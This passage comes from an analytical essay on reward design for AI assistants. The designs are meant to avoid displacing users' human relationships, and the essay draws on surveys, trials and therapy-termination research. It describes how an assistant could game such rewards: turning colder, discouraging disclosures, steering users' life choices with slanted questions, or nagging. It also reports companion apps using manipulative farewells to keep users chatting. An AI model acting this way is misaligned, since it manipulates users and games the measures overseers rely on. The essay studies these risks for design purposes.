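The simplest fix is to drop a from the formula and reward growth in h. The assistant is then no longer rewarded for withdrawing from Ana or penalized for keeping Ben company. But h can grow for reasons unrelated to the assistant, such as Ana's sister moving to the same city, and it can grow slightly even while the assistant takes over most of Ana's evenings.

Another option penalizes the share only when the user has people available, which exempts Ben. But Ana would also be exempt if she lost touch with everyone, so the assistant would escape the penalty by making her more isolated. The developer would have to determine who is available before the assistant has had any influence, and availability is hard to judge. A young person with two living parents may find neither easy to talk to. Among the French respondents who had used AI for personal problems, 19% said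 that seeing a psychologist cost too much. Nguyen and colleagues describe a user whose chatbot encouraged her to see a therapist. She replied that she could not afford one and was beginning to hate herself.

A cap on the fall in h is more promising. It requires that support from other people not drop by more than a set amount compared with a baseline. Ben's h cannot fall below zero, so the cap never applies to him. Ana can spend six or sixteen hours a week with the assistant, provided she doesn't see less of her sister and friends than she otherwise would have. The drop that the cap limits is close to the definition of displacement.

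The last repair measures how concentrated a person's support is over all its sources, with a formula that economists use for market power:

C = p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + …

Each p is one source's share of the total, and C is 1 when all the support comes from one source. Suppose Ana spends two hours a week with her sister and one hour with each friend. The table compares the measures, using a cap that allows h to fall by one hour.

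| Situation | a | h | Share s | Growth in h | Cap on the fall in h | Concentration C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana now | 6 | 4 | 0.60 | 0 | met | 0.42 |
| The assistant halves its time | 3 | 4 | 0.43 | 0 | met | 0.31 |
| Her sister and friends double theirs | 6 | 8 | 0.43 | +4 | met | 0.31 |
| The assistant replaces her two friends | 8 | 2 | 0.80 | −2 | broken | 0.68 |
| Ben now | 7 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | met | 1.00 |
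| Ben with a weekly half-hour call | 7 | 0.5 | 0.93 | +0.5 | met | 0.88 |

Concentration has the same flaw as the share in the second and third rows. It favours new contacts over more time with old ones. If Ana reached eight hours by adding four new people for an hour each, C would be 0.23. But it also penalizes a close marriage. A woman who gets nine hours of support from her husband and one from a friend has a C of 0.82. If she then spends three hours a week with the assistant, C falls to 0.54, so the assistant would earn a reward for becoming one of her sources of support.

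The cap gives sensible results for all six rows, but it has two limits. If it is measured from Ana's starting point, it doesn't account for friends she would have made without the assistant, while a randomized baseline protects users only on average. The cap also doesn't measure abilities, so Ana could keep all her friends and still lose the ability to settle a quarrel with one of them.

### Lowering the share without helping

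An assistant can reduce a penalty on *s* in unusually many easy ways, starting with becoming colder. Shorter, flatter replies lower *a* immediately, without any change in Ana's life. In the Elon poll, 24% said they would miss AI a lot if they could no longer talk to it about personal matters, and these are probably the users with the highest shares.

If the developer counts disclosures, the assistant can instead discourage them, for example by changing the subject when Ana mentions that she can't sleep. The worry then no longer counts toward a, but Ana may not tell anyone else. Of the young French people who had used AI for personal problems, 35% said they did so to talk about things they tell nobody, as did 43% of those with signs of an anxiety disorder. One respondent told Elon's researchers that they confided in a chatbot about how depressed they really were, while putting on a fake smile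 so that friends and family would not worry. An assistant that trained this person to stop confiding in it would lower its share but leave them confiding in nobody.

There is a third route if the company estimates h from what users say in the chat. The assistant can ask about Ana's sister every evening, and each answer adds to the evidence that Ana has a sister she talks to. Asking may be kind, but it doesn't change her four hours.

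The company could also fail to count time spent with other chatbots. If Ana moves three of her six hours to a different one, her measured share falls to 0.43 while her real chatbot share stays at 0.6. In Elon's poll, 47% regularly used two or more chatbots, so many users could easily do this. The problem is worse with a concentration measure unless it counts all chatbots as one source, because Ben could halve his C by splitting his time between two of them.

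Chat logs are poor evidence of h even when nobody games them, because users may never mention a routine call. Nguyen and colleagues tested whether language models could spot signs of overreliance in donated conversations. The models did well at detecting explicit claims that the chatbot was uniquely important to the user, but every version tested missed all five cases in which users indicated that they had no need to talk to others. The researchers concluded that detecting displacement may require usage patterns over time and users' own reports. They also removed 41 of the 155 transcripts because these were purely role-play. An automatic count of Ana's relationships could easily include a fictional boyfriend from such a conversation.

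### Whether a share is the right target

Many people live well with one confidant. If a widower talks for an hour a week with his daughter and an hour with an assistant, the assistant's share of his support is 0.5, close to the figure for Ana, but this need not be a concern. The amount of human support he has matters more than the assistant's share.

A high share may also result from isolation. The French research centre CRÉDOC found that 40% of people who use AI for emotional or relational purposes always or often feel alone, compared with 18% of everyone else. If loneliness leads people to chatbots, a penalty on the share makes the assistant least useful to the loneliest users. However, *From Chatbots to Confidants* (2026), a survey of 4,641 people in seven countries, found that married people and those with higher socioeconomic status were among the most likely to use AI for emotional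 support. The two results are compatible, because surveys of who uses chatbots can't show who relies on them for most of their support. A married person who sometimes confides in a chatbot counts as a user but probably has a low share.

Even so, there is a good case for monitoring the assistant's share of a user's support. The taxonomy that OpenAI reviewed with clinicians lists exclusive attachment as a warning sign. Nguyen and colleagues also consider it one, and found that overreliance mattered more when users had less access to other support. Tracking the share would also reveal changes that no single reply shows, such as Ana no longer ringing her friends.

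Another argument for the penalty is that an assistant can disappear. When the companion app Soulmate shut down, some users reported grief, anxiety and trouble sleeping, according to earlier research that Nguyen and colleagues cite. People lose friends too, but a company can withdraw an assistant from all its users on the same day, including those who have nobody else. Ben faces this risk as much as Ana does, even if he is content with the arrangement.

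The share differs from exclusivity, however. Ana could get 90% of her support from the assistant during a hard winter and still call her sister first if she found a lump in her breast. Someone else might get only 30% of his support from a chatbot but be steadily dropping friends because it told him they were jealous. In the Elon poll, 6% said their bot at times discouraged them from talking with other people. A rule against such remarks would address them directly, while a penalty on the share would take effect only after the user had lost the friends.

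The share is therefore more useful as a warning sign than as a reward. If it rises over several months in a trial group and h falls compared with the control group, the developer has reason to examine the assistant's behavior. But there may be nothing to fix if the share rises because users have added conversations with the assistant while the rest of their lives stayed the same.

### The cost of mapping relationships

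Calculating h requires knowing whom Ana talks to and roughly how often. A full ego network also includes how she feels about each person and whether they know one another. Her sister and friends never agreed to be included. Nguyen and colleagues raise the same concern about donated conversations, which contain details about partners and relatives who did not consent. They also warn that monitoring for risky reliance could become surveillance, especially if a company keeps the results as profiles or reuses them to personalize the product and increase engagement. A list of users who have nobody else to talk to could also help sellers target them.

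The map would also damage a quality that draws some people to chatbots. *Chatting with Confidants or Corporations?* (2026) found that users of companion apps felt safe confiding in a bot because it was not part of their social circle and could not gossip. If the assistant starts asking who their friends are and how often they meet, it may no longer feel separate. Only 31% of the people in Elon's poll had a lot of trust or complete trust that their conversations with AI were private. If questions about relationships made users more guarded, they would disclose less to the assistant, and its share would improve on a measure that counts disclosures.

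Measuring the share for trials requires much less data than measuring it for each user. A developer can invite a random sample of adults to answer a short survey run by a separate team. The survey can ask how many people support them and for roughly how many hours, how much they use all chatbots combined, and whom they would contact first in an emergency, without asking for names. The team can delete the individual answers once it has the group averages, and the assistant never needs to see them. Ana would spend five minutes on the survey twice a year and would not have to name her sister.

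## Rewarding offline social activity

Instead of holding down the assistant's share of Ana's support, a developer could reward the assistant for increasing the time she spends with other people. Those hours also change for reasons unrelated to the assistant, so the reward has to be its effect on them:

E = H(with this assistant) − H(with the baseline)

H is the person's weekly hours of contact with people some months later, and E is H minus what it would have been with the baseline. Training maximizes R + μE, where μ is how much usefulness the developer will give up for one added hour of weekly contact. If Ana goes from four hours to six but would have reached five with the baseline, E is 1.

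As with dependence, the company can estimate E only by comparing randomly assigned groups. Suppose people's weekly contact has a standard deviation of eight hours and a new version of the assistant adds half an hour. By the usual formula for comparing two averages, the company needs about 4,000 people in each group to detect the difference reliably. A large company can run tests of that size for a few versions a year.

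### Measuring contact with people

The short form of the Lubben Social Network Scale has six questions about how many relatives and how many friends a person sees or hears from at least once a month, can talk to about private matters, and could call on for help. Each answer scores from 0 to 5, and a total below 12 out of 30 suggests a risk of isolation. If Ana counts her sister and both friends each time, she scores 9. She would still score 9 if she doubled her hours with them, because the scale only counts people. It works for a yearly check but detects little of what changes in a month.

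The UCLA Loneliness Scale measures how often someone feels left out or short of companionship. It can detect loneliness that a count of hours spent with others would miss, since people can be lonely at a party. But an assistant can lower the score by being good company, so a lower score doesn't show that the user saw anyone.

Short daily phone surveys that ask whom people have been with in the past hour rely less on memory. But people are most likely to skip them when they are busy, often with other people.

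Phones can also detect social contact without users having to report it. In the 2014 StudentLife study, Rui Wang, Andrew Campbell and colleagues at Dartmouth College followed 48 students for a ten-week term with an app that detected nearby conversation from sound, without recording the words, and tracked movement, location and sleep. Students who were around more conversation tended to report fewer symptoms of depression. The app could not distinguish a student's own conversations from those of people nearby.

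Matthias Mehl's Electronically Activated Recorder saves short audio clips, which researchers listen to and classify. In a 2010 study, it recorded 79 students for 30 seconds every 12.5 minutes over four days, or 4% of the time. The clips show what people talk about, but they also capture friends and strangers who aren't in the study.

The measures can disagree about the same hour of Ana's week.

| One extra hour a week | Lubben score | Question about time with people in person | Microphone that detects speech |
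|---|---|---|---|
| Dinner with an old friend | unchanged | rises | rises |
| Phone call to her sister | unchanged | unchanged | may rise |
| Talking aloud to the assistant | unchanged | unchanged | may rise |
| Television with the sound on | unchanged | unchanged | may rise |

### A randomized trial without an untreated group

In a well-known trial of chatbots and social contact, researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day over four weeks (Fang, Liu et al., 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*). Participants typed, spoke to a chatbot with a neutral voice, or spoke to one with a more expressive, engaging voice. In each mode, they discussed topics of their choice, set non-personal topics, or set personal topics, for nine combinations in all. The trial produced over 300,000 messages.

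At the start and end of the study, participants filled in questionnaires on loneliness (scored from 1 to 4), contact with real people (0 to 5), emotional dependence on the chatbot (1 to 5) and problematic use of it (1 to 5). The first two questionnaires were short versions of the UCLA and Lubben scales. Neither the mode nor the type of conversation had a significant effect on any of the four outcomes.

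However, the chatbots differed in how often they encouraged people to socialize. Fang and colleagues ran automated classifiers over the messages and found that the text version reminded people of the value of human connection in about 23% of its messages and suggested social activities in about 15%. Both voice versions did so less often. The extra encouragement did not detectably change how much people socialized. This is only weak evidence that encouragement fails, because the versions differed in many other ways and Lubben scores barely move in four weeks. With about 327 people in each mode, the trial could also miss any effect smaller than about a fifth of a standard deviation.

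Participants were on average less lonely at the end of the trial, but it had no group without a chatbot. The drop could be due to the chatbot, the passing of a month, or a tendency for people who join a study at a low point to recover anyway. The trial compared some ways of using ChatGPT with others, so E for the assistant as a whole remains unknown.

The result that most press accounts repeated is a correlation. Across groups, people who chose to use the chatbot more ended up lonelier, less social, more dependent and more prone to problematic use. The researchers assigned the mode and the topic, but participants decided how long to talk. The researchers adjusted for starting scores, which accounts for people who were already lonely on the first day, but not for someone whose relationship ended in the second week and who then talked to ChatGPT every night.

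Some of the paper's more detailed analyses do report differences between the groups. At long daily use, for instance, the neutral voice was associated with less contact with people. But these comparisons adjust for time spent, which the assigned voice affected, since people with a voice version chose to talk for longer. If an engaging voice keeps talkative people talking for longer, then participants with equal minutes in two groups are different sorts of people, and randomization no longer makes them comparable. Other associations were mixed, with participants who saw the chatbot as a friend reporting less contact with people and those who felt that it showed concern for them reporting slightly more.

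*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025), a smaller experiment, makes the missing comparison. It randomly assigned 183 people either to talk to a companion chatbot or to play word games for ten minutes a day over three weeks, and found no significant overall effect on their social lives. With about 90 people per group, the experiment could reliably detect only an effect of about 0.4 standard deviations or more, which would be a big change from three weeks of short chats.

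### Two studies that lasted a year

Harm from companionship may take longer than a month to appear, and observational studies can run long enough to detect it. The 2026 follow-up of Character.AI users, *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 people and 439 of them again about a year later. At the second survey, people who used chatbots more intensively spent less time with others in person (a standardized coefficient of −0.17), and people who spent more time with others were happier (about 0.14). The product of the two, about −0.02, is the association through human contact. Once the researchers accounted for contact, heavy use no longer had a significant association with well-being. They interpret this as consistent with chatbots displacing human contact.

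The result is also consistent with less time with people leading to more chatbot use. The survey asked about time with people only at follow-up, so the researchers could not tell whether anyone's contact had fallen, and they measured it at the same time as chatbot use. In a sensitivity analysis, they replaced follow-up chatbot use with simulated values between those of the first and second surveys. The negative association between chatbot use and well-being held throughout, but it shrank as the simulated values approached those from the first survey, where the order of events is clear.

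The contact measure is a single question about average daily time spent with people in person over the past week, including colleagues. A receptionist who lives alone would score high, while a retired man who phones his brother every evening might score in the lowest category. Dropout is another problem, because heavy users and people with higher well-being were less likely to return. The researchers applied a statistical correction, but it can only adjust for differences they measured.

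Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, had better data for working out whether chatbot use or loneliness came first. They followed more than 2,000 adults in four countries for a year, surveying them four times according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*. Increased chatbot use predicted increased loneliness, as measured by a single question about emotional isolation. On a broader and steadier measure of social connection, feeling less connected predicted more chatbot use later, but chatbot use did not significantly predict less connection. Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory and urge caution.

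The evidence therefore supports the claim that isolation leads people to use chatbots, but whether it supports the reverse depends on the question asked. Repeated surveys compare each person with themselves over time, so stable traits such as shyness can't be the whole explanation. A new illness or a job loss could still increase both chatbot use and loneliness.

These studies suggest a risk in training on correlations. Suppose a developer trains a reward model to predict, from users' conversations with the assistant, how much contact they later have with people. Because heavy users see fewer people, the reward model will probably score short conversations higher, and training will produce an assistant that ends conversations early. If heavy users turned to the assistant because they were already lonely, this would deprive them of company without benefiting them.

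### Learning from steps

HeartSteps, a series of experiments on physical activity, shows how a program can learn from what people do away from it without relying on such correlations. In the first version, Predrag Klasnja, Susan Murphy and colleagues gave 44 sedentary adults a wristband that counted steps and an app that could suggest a short walk or a break from sitting. Five times a day for six weeks, the app decided at random whether to send a suggestion. Compared with sending nothing, a suggestion increased steps over the next half hour by about 14% on average, a result on the edge of statistical significance. Suggestions to walk had a larger effect than suggestions to stand up, and the effect faded over time.

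This design, a micro-randomized trial, randomizes what each person receives at each decision point instead of assigning people to separate groups. Over three months, a participant reaches about 450 of these points, so the app can learn what works for her by comparing the times she received a treatment with the times she did not.

*Personalized HeartSteps* (2020), by Peng Liao and colleagues, describes a reinforcement learning algorithm for the next version of HeartSteps. The algorithm set the probability of sending a prompt at each moment, based on factors such as location and recent activity. Its reward was the step count over the following 30 minutes, on a logarithmic scale so that one long hike would not dominate. It always kept some chance of sending a prompt and some chance of not sending one, which let the researchers keep estimating the prompts' causal effects.

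A reward for the next half hour would push an algorithm to send whenever there was any gain at all, and people would soon start ignoring it. Liao and colleagues therefore tracked the burden of earlier prompts, which they called dosage:

burden(next) = δ · burden(now) + 1 if the app sent a prompt, or + 0 if it did not

Here δ is slightly below 1. At δ = 0.95, with five decision points a day, a prompt keeps about 77% of its original weight after a day and about 17% after a week. The algorithm estimated how much a higher burden would weaken later prompts and sent a prompt when the expected immediate gain exceeded that loss.

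An assistant could borrow much of HeartSteps' design. On randomly chosen evenings it could ask Ana whether she has plans with anyone, and a short survey two days later could ask whom she has seen. It could keep a burden score for such questions and ask less often as the score rises. But a prompt to walk can produce steps within minutes, while friendships take much longer to develop. If the question leads Ana to call her sister on Tuesday instead of on Sunday as usual, a two-day window records a gain even though she made no more calls that week. A window long enough to catch the missed Sunday call would also include the effects of questions asked on other evenings. HeartSteps also used a wristband to count steps fairly directly, and no comparable device measures good company.

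### Facebook's points for conversation

A measure of social activity can go wrong even when a company can observe the interactions directly. In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg announced that Facebook's News Feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", which he contrasted with passively watching videos and reading news. He expected people to spend less time on the site but value that time more. His intent was similar to the objective here, which is to reward contact between people instead of attention.

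To rank posts, Facebook needed a number that its software could predict for each one. Keach Hagey and Jeff Horwitz described the scoring in *The Wall Street Journal* in September 2021, using internal documents that former employee Frances Haugen had taken with her. A like was worth one point, an emoji reaction or a plain reshare five, and a substantial comment up to 30, with adjustments for how close the two people interacting were. Posts with higher predicted scores for a user appeared higher in that user's feed.

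Comments stop being a reasonable proxy for conversation once publishers know that comments increase reach. Outrage gets people to comment, so a family quarrel about immigration scores higher than a baby photo that everyone likes without commenting. According to the documents, Facebook's researchers found that misinformation and toxic material were unusually common among reshares. Political parties in Europe told the company that they had become more negative to suit the new ranking, and one Polish party's staff estimated that the negative share of their posts had risen from half to 80%. Facebook later reduced some of the effect for posts about politics and health. According to the documents, Zuckerberg was reluctant to extend the change if it would greatly reduce measured interaction. The company replied that any ranking system could promote harmful posts and that its changes were not the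 source of the world's divisions.

Two problems carry over to assistants. Content producers adapted to the score faster than the company corrected it, and a language model in training adapts faster than any publisher. Once the score had become a company goal, staff still had to argue against it after the company's own researchers had shown the harm.

### Raising the hours without helping

If the reward depends on hours or on the number of meetings, an assistant can raise it most easily by encouraging shallow ones. It is easier to persuade Ana to go to a weekly pub quiz with strangers than to tell her sister why she has been avoiding her. Some friendships start at pub quizzes, but in Mehl's 2010 recordings, the happiest students had about twice as many substantive conversations as the unhappiest and about a third as much small talk. A later analysis of 486 people confirmed the link with substantive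 conversation and found no clear link with small talk. Asking Ana in a daily survey whether she was glad she went would help a little, but the assistant's comments beforehand may influence her answer.

Nagging also increases the reward, at least for a while. If one question in ten leads to a meeting, asking every evening produces more meetings than asking once a week, and some users will go out partly to have something to report. Others will delete the app. Unless the developer keeps surveying the people who left, average social activity among the remaining users may rise because the most isolated users tired of the questions and left first. The comparison has to include everyone assigned to a version, whether or not they still use it.

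More social contact can also include contact with people who are bad for the user. One of Ana's old friends might drink heavily and get her drinking again, or a colleague might be friendly mainly because he sells insurance. An assistant rewarded for hours of offline contact has no incentive to mention this, and it has an incentive to present Ana's doubts as the ordinary nerves of someone out of practice. A rule can forbid the assistant from discouraging contact with people in general, but it must still let the assistant agree with Ana when she says that somebody treats her badly.

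Comparing each user with her own past also rewards the assistant for changes it did not cause. People often turn to a chatbot at a low point, after a move or a breakup, and many would have recovered anyway. Social activity also changes with the academic calendar. Conversation in the StudentLife data was high when the term began and fell as deadlines approached, so a student assistant launched during spring break would seem to reduce conversation, while one launched a few weeks before the break would seem to increase it. Reinforcement learning would then strengthen whatever the assistant happened to be saying when users' social activity rose. Randomly assigning users to groups removes both errors from comparisons between the groups, because recovery and the calendar affect each group alike.

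### A reason to steer a life

Any reward for how a user's life turns out gives the assistant an incentive to steer that life. The incentive is especially strong here because the assistant can raise E only by changing how Ana spends her days, and any change that adds hours with people raises E.

Most of the large effects come from major life decisions. Ana would see more people if she gave up remote work, joined a church, moved in with her sister, or left a partner who dislikes her friends. An assistant that nudged her towards one of these would raise E more than it would by asking a hundred questions about her weekend plans. It could do this without lying. To steer her away from remote work, for example, it could ask about colleagues more often than about commuting, or bring up her complaints about working alone but not those about her old office. Each reply would pass a grader, and Ana would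 think, perhaps correctly, that she had made up her own mind.

Withholding credit for effects that pass through the user's state can't help, because here those effects are the whole reward. The developer could forbid the assistant from recommending major life changes, but the assistant could still steer users with slanted questions. The developer could also use a shorter window, as HeartSteps did, so that a decision that takes months to produce results adds nothing to the reward. That weakens the incentive to steer, but it also discards most of the benefit the objective was meant to produce.

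How hard a company optimizes also matters. Choosing the best of five versions after a six-month trial is mild optimization, and if the winner succeeded through manipulation, there is a fair chance the transcripts would show it. Training on millions of conversations with the contact measure as the reward would reinforce whatever behavior raises it, including manipulation. The first use is defensible with existing measures. The second would require a method, which nobody has yet, for distinguishing an hour of contact that Ana chose from one the assistant manipulated her into.

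### Surveillance, and people who want fewer hours

HeartSteps required data on how many steps a volunteer took. Rewarding an assistant for users' social contact requires data about other people, and more accurate methods collect more detail about their lives. A microphone that can distinguish friends from television also picks up what the friends say. Location data precise enough to show that Ana met someone will also show that she visited a clinic. Surveying a paid sample every six months is less precise, but it is enough for choosing between versions of the assistant. The more accurate methods would mostly be useful for rewarding single conversations, which is riskier anyway.

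The formula also values an added hour equally for everyone. Someone who sees colleagues all day and wants a silent evening loses something when an assistant talks her into dinner. The developer could count hours only up to a number that the user chooses:

rewarded hours = the smaller of H and T

The reward caps H at T, the weekly hours of contact the user says she wants, and compares the capped hours between groups. If she wants five hours, a sixth adds nothing to the assistant's reward. A separate survey should ask for T before she has talked to the assistant much, since the assistant could otherwise raise the cap by persuading her that she ought to be more sociable. People change their minds about how much company they want, so a cap set in March may be wrong by October.

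These measures also miss some of disabled people's social contact. A speech detector records nothing when two deaf friends sign to each other. A question about in-person contact leaves out the online group of a man with chronic fatigue, who has known the same six people there for ten years and may need two days in bed after an evening out. If the reward doesn't count such contact, training will push the assistant to treat it as a poor substitute, and the assistant will suggest to these users that their friendships aren't quite real.

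### Ana's dinners and Ben's calls

Ana's situation is the best case for this objective. She has three people nearby, and the only obstacle may be that nobody suggests an evening together. If the assistant asks about it once a week and she starts having dinner with a friend on Thursdays, her contact with people rises from four hours a week to six. A randomized comparison would credit the assistant with any increase beyond that of similar users who had the baseline. The assistant also doesn't have to cut her six hours with it, as it would under a penalty on its share of her support. However, it earns the same reward if she spends the two extra hours with her sister out of guilt because it kept asking.

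Ben's H is zero and will stay near zero, so the assistant can gain or lose almost nothing from him under E. In principle, that is better than penalizing the assistant for keeping him company. But the same model serves Ben and Ana, and after training on thousands of people like Ana, it will have learned to ask about plans. Asking Ben every Thursday whom he is seeing this weekend would be cruel. A burden score might eventually stop the assistant from asking, and a T that Ben sets himself would do so sooner.

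Ben might want a volunteer to phone him for half an hour a week. Even if phone calls counted, he would stay in the lowest category of the question used with the Character.AI users, less than ten minutes a day. An hour of video calls with a cousin abroad would not change his category either. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports lower well-being among people with small networks who seek emotional support from AI companions, as Ben does. A developer who mistook that association for a causal effect might train the assistant to be more distant with him, even though he has nobody else to talk to that evening.

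## Graduation: ending help when its goal is met

When an assistant is rewarded for increasing users' offline contact, the developer has decided that a better life means more time with people. Psychotherapists mostly leave that decision to the client. Therapist and client agree on a goal, work towards it, and stop once the client has reached it. Graduation is planned from the start in the same way, and happens when the user has met the goal and maintains it without further help. An assistant trained for graduation would earn its reward only after the user could manage without it.

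### How therapists and coaches plan an ending

Therapists start planning for the end of therapy in the first sessions. The Zur Institute, which trains therapists, advises them to explain at the outset how therapy may end, including the client's right to stop at any time. Therapist and client also agree on goals. The Society for the Advancement of Psychotherapy's *6 Strategies for Ethical Termination of Psychotherapy* calls reaching those goals the most desired reason for ending.

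Many therapists track progress with a questionnaire. One of the best known is the OQ-45, developed by the psychologist Michael Lambert and his colleagues, which has 45 questions about symptoms, relationships, and functioning at work or in study. Scores run from 0 to 180, and higher is worse. Clients fill it in regularly, and the therapist can compare their scores with the usual course of people who started at a similar level. *Disentangling the Therapist Effect* describes routine practice in which clients averaged about 80 before treatment and 60 after it. A drop of more than 18 points counted as reliable, meaning too large to put down to measurement error. The 17.1% who dropped out improved less. The study has opening scores for 4,678 clients but closing scores for only 2,835, so the average of 60 leaves out many who started.

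Towards the end of treatment, therapists often space out sessions from weekly to fortnightly to monthly, so that the client practises managing alone while help is still available. The therapist and client also write a relapse plan that lists the early signs that the trouble is returning, what helped last time, and whom to contact. Some therapists add a booster session a few months later.

Under Standard 10.10 of the American Psychological Association's *Ethical Principles of Psychologists and Code of Conduct* (2017), psychologists in the United States sometimes have a duty, as well as a right, to end therapy. As The Trust, an insurer of psychologists, quotes the standard, therapy should end when it becomes reasonably clear that the client "no longer needs the service", is not likely to benefit, or is being harmed. A therapist who keeps seeing a client who has recovered is breaking this rule,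 even if the sessions are pleasant. The Society for the Advancement of Psychotherapy's *Termination and Abandonment* distinguishes a proper ending from abandonment, in which a therapist leaves a client who still needs care. The Australian Psychological Society's *Managing the end of therapeutic relationships* warns that even a proper ending can cause some clients distress and a fear of abandonment.

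Coaches have looser rules. Under the International Coaching Federation's code of ethics, they should respect a client's right to stop and should watch for signs that the client is getting less out of the coaching. If they see such signs, they should change the arrangement or suggest another coach or resource. A coach can follow this code and still continue indefinitely with a satisfied client who no longer needs coaching.

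### People who leave when they are well enough

Early research on the length of therapy treated sessions like doses of a drug. The review *How Do Time Limits Affect Our Psychotherapies?* describes the classic estimate that about half of patients improve measurably by eight sessions and about three quarters by 26. Later researchers studied routine practice, found that only 20% of patients improved, after an average of five sessions, and argued for limits well above 20 sessions.

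*Dose-effect relations and responsive regulation of treatment duration* (Barkham, Connell and colleagues, 2006) found that therapy clients who attended fewer sessions recovered more often, the opposite of what we would expect if sessions worked like doses. The study covered 1,472 clients who started above the clinical cutoff on a distress questionnaire, and counted them as recovered if their scores improved reliably and ended below the cutoff. Of the clients who came once, 88% recovered, compared with 62% of those who came twelve times. The most likely explanation is that people leave when they reach what the researchers call a good-enough level. Quick improvers leave early, so the long courses of therapy contain the harder cases. *Duration of psychological therapy*, by Stiles, Barkham and Wheeler, later found similar recovery rates at all lengths of treatment among more than 26,000 patients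 at 50 UK services. *The effect of length, duration, and intensity of psychological therapy* also found no link between the number of sessions and the gains, and recommends deciding case by case when to stop.

*Duration of psychotherapy has little association with outcome*, a critical response to Stiles and colleagues, raises the serious objection that these figures cover only patients whose therapy had a planned ending. They exclude another 4,716 who filled in the questionnaire but whose ending was unplanned, a group that includes people who quit because therapy wasn't helping. In *Treatment as usual psychological therapy for complex post‐traumatic stress disorder*, a 2026 study in Scotland, clinicians said that 68 of 79 patients who completed therapy had improved, as had 24 of 39 who ended before it was complete, but only 2 of 10 dropouts. The numbers are small and the clinicians were judging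 their own work. Still, the research supports letting the length of help vary from person to person, but it doesn't justify assuming that everyone who leaves has recovered.

People can easily mistake leaving an app for graduating from it. CrisisTalk cites an estimate that only 4% of people who download a mental health app are still using it 15 days later. If leaving counted as graduating, an app with that retention rate could claim a 96% success rate.

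### A reward for goals that hold

The simplest graduation objective adds a term G to the usefulness score:

G = 1 if the user's goal is met at the end and still holds at follow-up without further help, and 0 otherwise

Without the last condition, an assistant that calms Ana down every night would get full credit for her calm. *Beyond Usage Time* (Meyer, Betz and colleagues, 2026) explains why time spent in an app cannot stand in for this condition. It describes four steps from use to benefit: opening the program, engaging properly with its exercises, learning a skill, and applying the skill in daily life. An app records the opening, but the benefit comes from applying the skill in daily life, which the app can't record. Someone who has learned the skill needs the program less, so falling use may be a good sign, while very heavy use may reflect distress or dependence. The argument is sound,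 although most of the researchers work for GAIA, the company behind the online depression program deprexis, which would gain if insurers stopped classing people as dropouts after a few inactive weeks.

A yes-or-no G gives the same score to someone who nearly reached the goal and someone who made no progress. Goal attainment scaling, which Thomas Kiresuk and Robert Sherman introduced in 1968 for mental health services, measures degrees of success. Before the work starts, the client and therapist write down five possible outcomes for each goal. The expected outcome scores 0, two better ones score +1 and +2, and two worse ones score −1 and −2. Ana might set two goals.

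| Score | Evenings with people that Ana arranges herself | Nights she lies awake worrying |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | none in a month | six or seven a week |
| −1 (her starting point) | one a month | four or five a week |
| 0 (expected) | two a month | two or three a week |
| +1 | three a month | one a week |
| +2 | four or more a month | none |

The scores combine into a single number:

T = 50 + 10 · Σwx / √(0.7 · Σw² + 0.3 · (Σw)²)

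Here x is the score on a goal, w is the weight the client gives it, and 0.3 is the assumed correlation between goals. T is 50 when every goal turns out as expected. With two goals of weight 1, the square root is about 1.61. Ana starts at −1 on both, so T is 37.6. After two months she arranges three evenings a month and lies awake two nights a week, so she scores +1 and 0, and T is 56.2. Three months later, having stopped discussing either goal with the assistant, she scores 0 on both and T is 50. She had gained 18.6 points when the help ended but kept only 12.4 at the follow-up, so a reward given at the end would have overstated the lasting gain by 50%.

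Ana might have settled into the new city without the assistant. As with referrals and offline contact, the company would need a randomized comparison to work out how much of the 12.4 points was due to the assistant.

### Topics, habits and use

A therapist and client both have reasons to finish. The client came with a particular problem, the client or an insurer usually pays a fee, and someone else may be waiting for the slot. These reasons don't apply to a general assistant. Michael Heinz, who helped develop Dartmouth College's therapy chatbot Therabot, told the Valley News (2026) that chatbots have no office hours or waiting list, and that this also makes them risky. Most people also open a general assistant with no end point in mind. Someone who came for help with a spreadsheet and mentioned in passing that he was feeling low would be puzzled by a request to set treatment goals.

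Graduation can mean the end of a topic, a habit, or all use of the assistant. When Ana's landlord returns her deposit, she has no reason to raise that topic again. If she stops running every message to her manager past the assistant, she ends a habit, although she may still use the assistant for other things. If she deletes her account, her use ends. Discharge from therapy usually ends all three, because the client came for one kind of help.

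People mostly stop asking about a topic on their own. Ending all use is a reasonable aim for a therapy app or for a companion that someone took up during a bad year, but rewarding a general assistant for it would penalize the assistant for being useful for other tasks, such as spreadsheets. A graduation reward has the most to offer for habits, because a habit of relying on the assistant can continue long after the problem that started it. For a general assistant, "without further help" should therefore mean without further help on that goal, so Ana could graduate from her nightly worrying sessions and still ask for a recipe the same evening.

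### Companions that resist a goodbye

Some companion apps try to keep users from leaving rather than planning for the help to end. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) had a language model play a user who said goodbye after four exchanges, 200 times on each of six popular apps. On five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies to the goodbye tried to hold the user back, for example by making them feel that they were leaving too early or that the companion would suffer. The rate ranged from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, which offers well-being support and belongs to a public benefit corporation, produced no such replies. This suggests that the behaviour is avoidable, though one app isn't enough to show why Flourish differed.

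In a follow-up experiment, 1,161 adults chatted for 15 minutes with a companion the researchers had built, then sent a farewell. After a neutral reply, they sent an average of 0.23 more messages and stayed for 16 seconds. When the companion replied that it wanted to say one more thing before they went, they sent an average of 3.60 more messages and stayed for 98 seconds. Curiosity and anger explained the extra engagement, not enjoyment. The researchers also read 250 conversations in which people had kept writing after a manipulative farewell, and in about three quarters of them the person said again that they wanted to leave. All of those messages would raise a reward based on continued use.

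Developers also can't rely on users to punish this behaviour. When De Freitas and colleagues showed the farewells to another 1,137 people, the needy and coercive ones made them more inclined to quit the app and to warn others about it. But the farewell that hinted at one more thing, which had kept people longest, scored no worse than a neutral goodbye on any of these measures.

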